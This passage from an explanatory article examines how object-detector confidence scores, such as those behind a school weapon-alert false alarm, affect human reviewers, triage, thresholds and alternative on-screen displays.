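A small calculation shows when following the score helps. A reviewer receives 100 alerts, half scored 0.95 and half scored 0.55, and would judge 80% of each group correctly without help. The reviewer accepts every alert scored 0.95 and judges the others independently.

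| Situation | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| accept every alert (calibrated scores) | 75% |
| ignore the scores and judge every alert | 80% |
| follow high scores, which are right 95% of the time | 87.5% |
| follow high scores, which are right 70% of the time | 75% |

A reviewer and a detector together do better than either alone when the reviewer relies on calibrated scores. Relying on overconfident scores gives worse results than ignoring them. The reviewer can't tell from the screen whether the scores are calibrated or overconfident, because it shows 0.95 in both cases.

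The reviewer might also stop looking carefully at alerts with high scores. To guard against this, the reviewer could record a judgement of the image before the software shows the score. This would keep the score from influencing the judgement, but would add a few seconds per alert.

### Reasons to show the score anyway

Software that hides the percentage still compares it with a threshold to decide what to report. A bare label such as "gun detected" looks the same whether the box barely passed the threshold or scored 0.99, and a user may well take it as a certainty.

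Scores also help people decide which alerts to check first, and only the order of the scores matters for this. Suppose a team has 200 alerts, of which 60 are real, and time to check only 50. If they choose at random, they will find about 15 real ones. If 40 of the 50 highest-scoring alerts are real, they will find all 40 by checking those 50 instead.

Developers can use the scores to locate faults. Ultralytics recommends listing correct detections with low scores separately from false detections with high scores, because the two call for different fixes. For false detections on background, it suggests training on more pictures of whatever triggered them. In the Kenwood case, that would mean pictures of crumpled, reflective snack bags, if the company's explanation is right.

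Many systems use the score to divide work between software and people. As Ultralytics describes it, they discard predictions below a low threshold, act automatically on those above a high one, and send the rest to a person, a second model or another sensor. The main weakness is that the system acts on high-scoring mistakes without anyone reviewing them. Omnilert's process is more cautious, because people review the alerts that pass its threshold. How high to set the upper threshold depends on the harm a false alarm can do, which is much greater when armed officers confront a teenager than when a parcel is sorted wrongly.

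### Other ways to display it

Instead of "gun 90%", a screen could show a frequency, such as "3 of the last 200 alerts like this one showed a weapon". This takes the rarity of weapons into account and makes clear that the figure describes a group of alerts. However, someone has to record the outcome of every alert, and it is easy to read too much into small counts. Even if 45% of alerts were real, five in a row would all be false about 5% of the time, so "0 of 5" can be more reassuring than it should be.

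Wording such as "possible weapon, needs review" avoids false precision and shows the reader what to do. It also hides differences, since alerts scored 0.60 and 0.95 might get the same phrase. If the software chooses the phrase from the raw score, any error in the score carries over to the phrase. "Very likely a gun" is as misleading as "90%" when only 1% of such alerts are real. Developers should therefore choose the phrase for each score range according to how often alerts in that range turned out to be right.

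Most detectors hide the runner-up, but showing it would help when two listed classes compete. A user who saw "Dog 64%, person 62%" would know that the label could easily have been "person". Showing the runner-up helps less when the object belongs to no class on the list. A detector trained only on guns has no score for a bag of crisps or a clarinet, so it has no runner-up to show.

These arguments rest on arithmetic and on how detectors work. To find out which display leads people to better decisions, researchers would need to test the displays with users, preferably on images where the object is as rare as it will be in practice.

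For an alarm like the one at Kenwood, the review status matters more than any of these. A cancelled alert could show the word "cancelled" across the image, so that it stays visible however far someone zooms in. The screen could also show the share of real objects that the detector missed in tests with the site's own cameras. Unlike the percentage on a box, that figure would appear even when the detector reports nothing.
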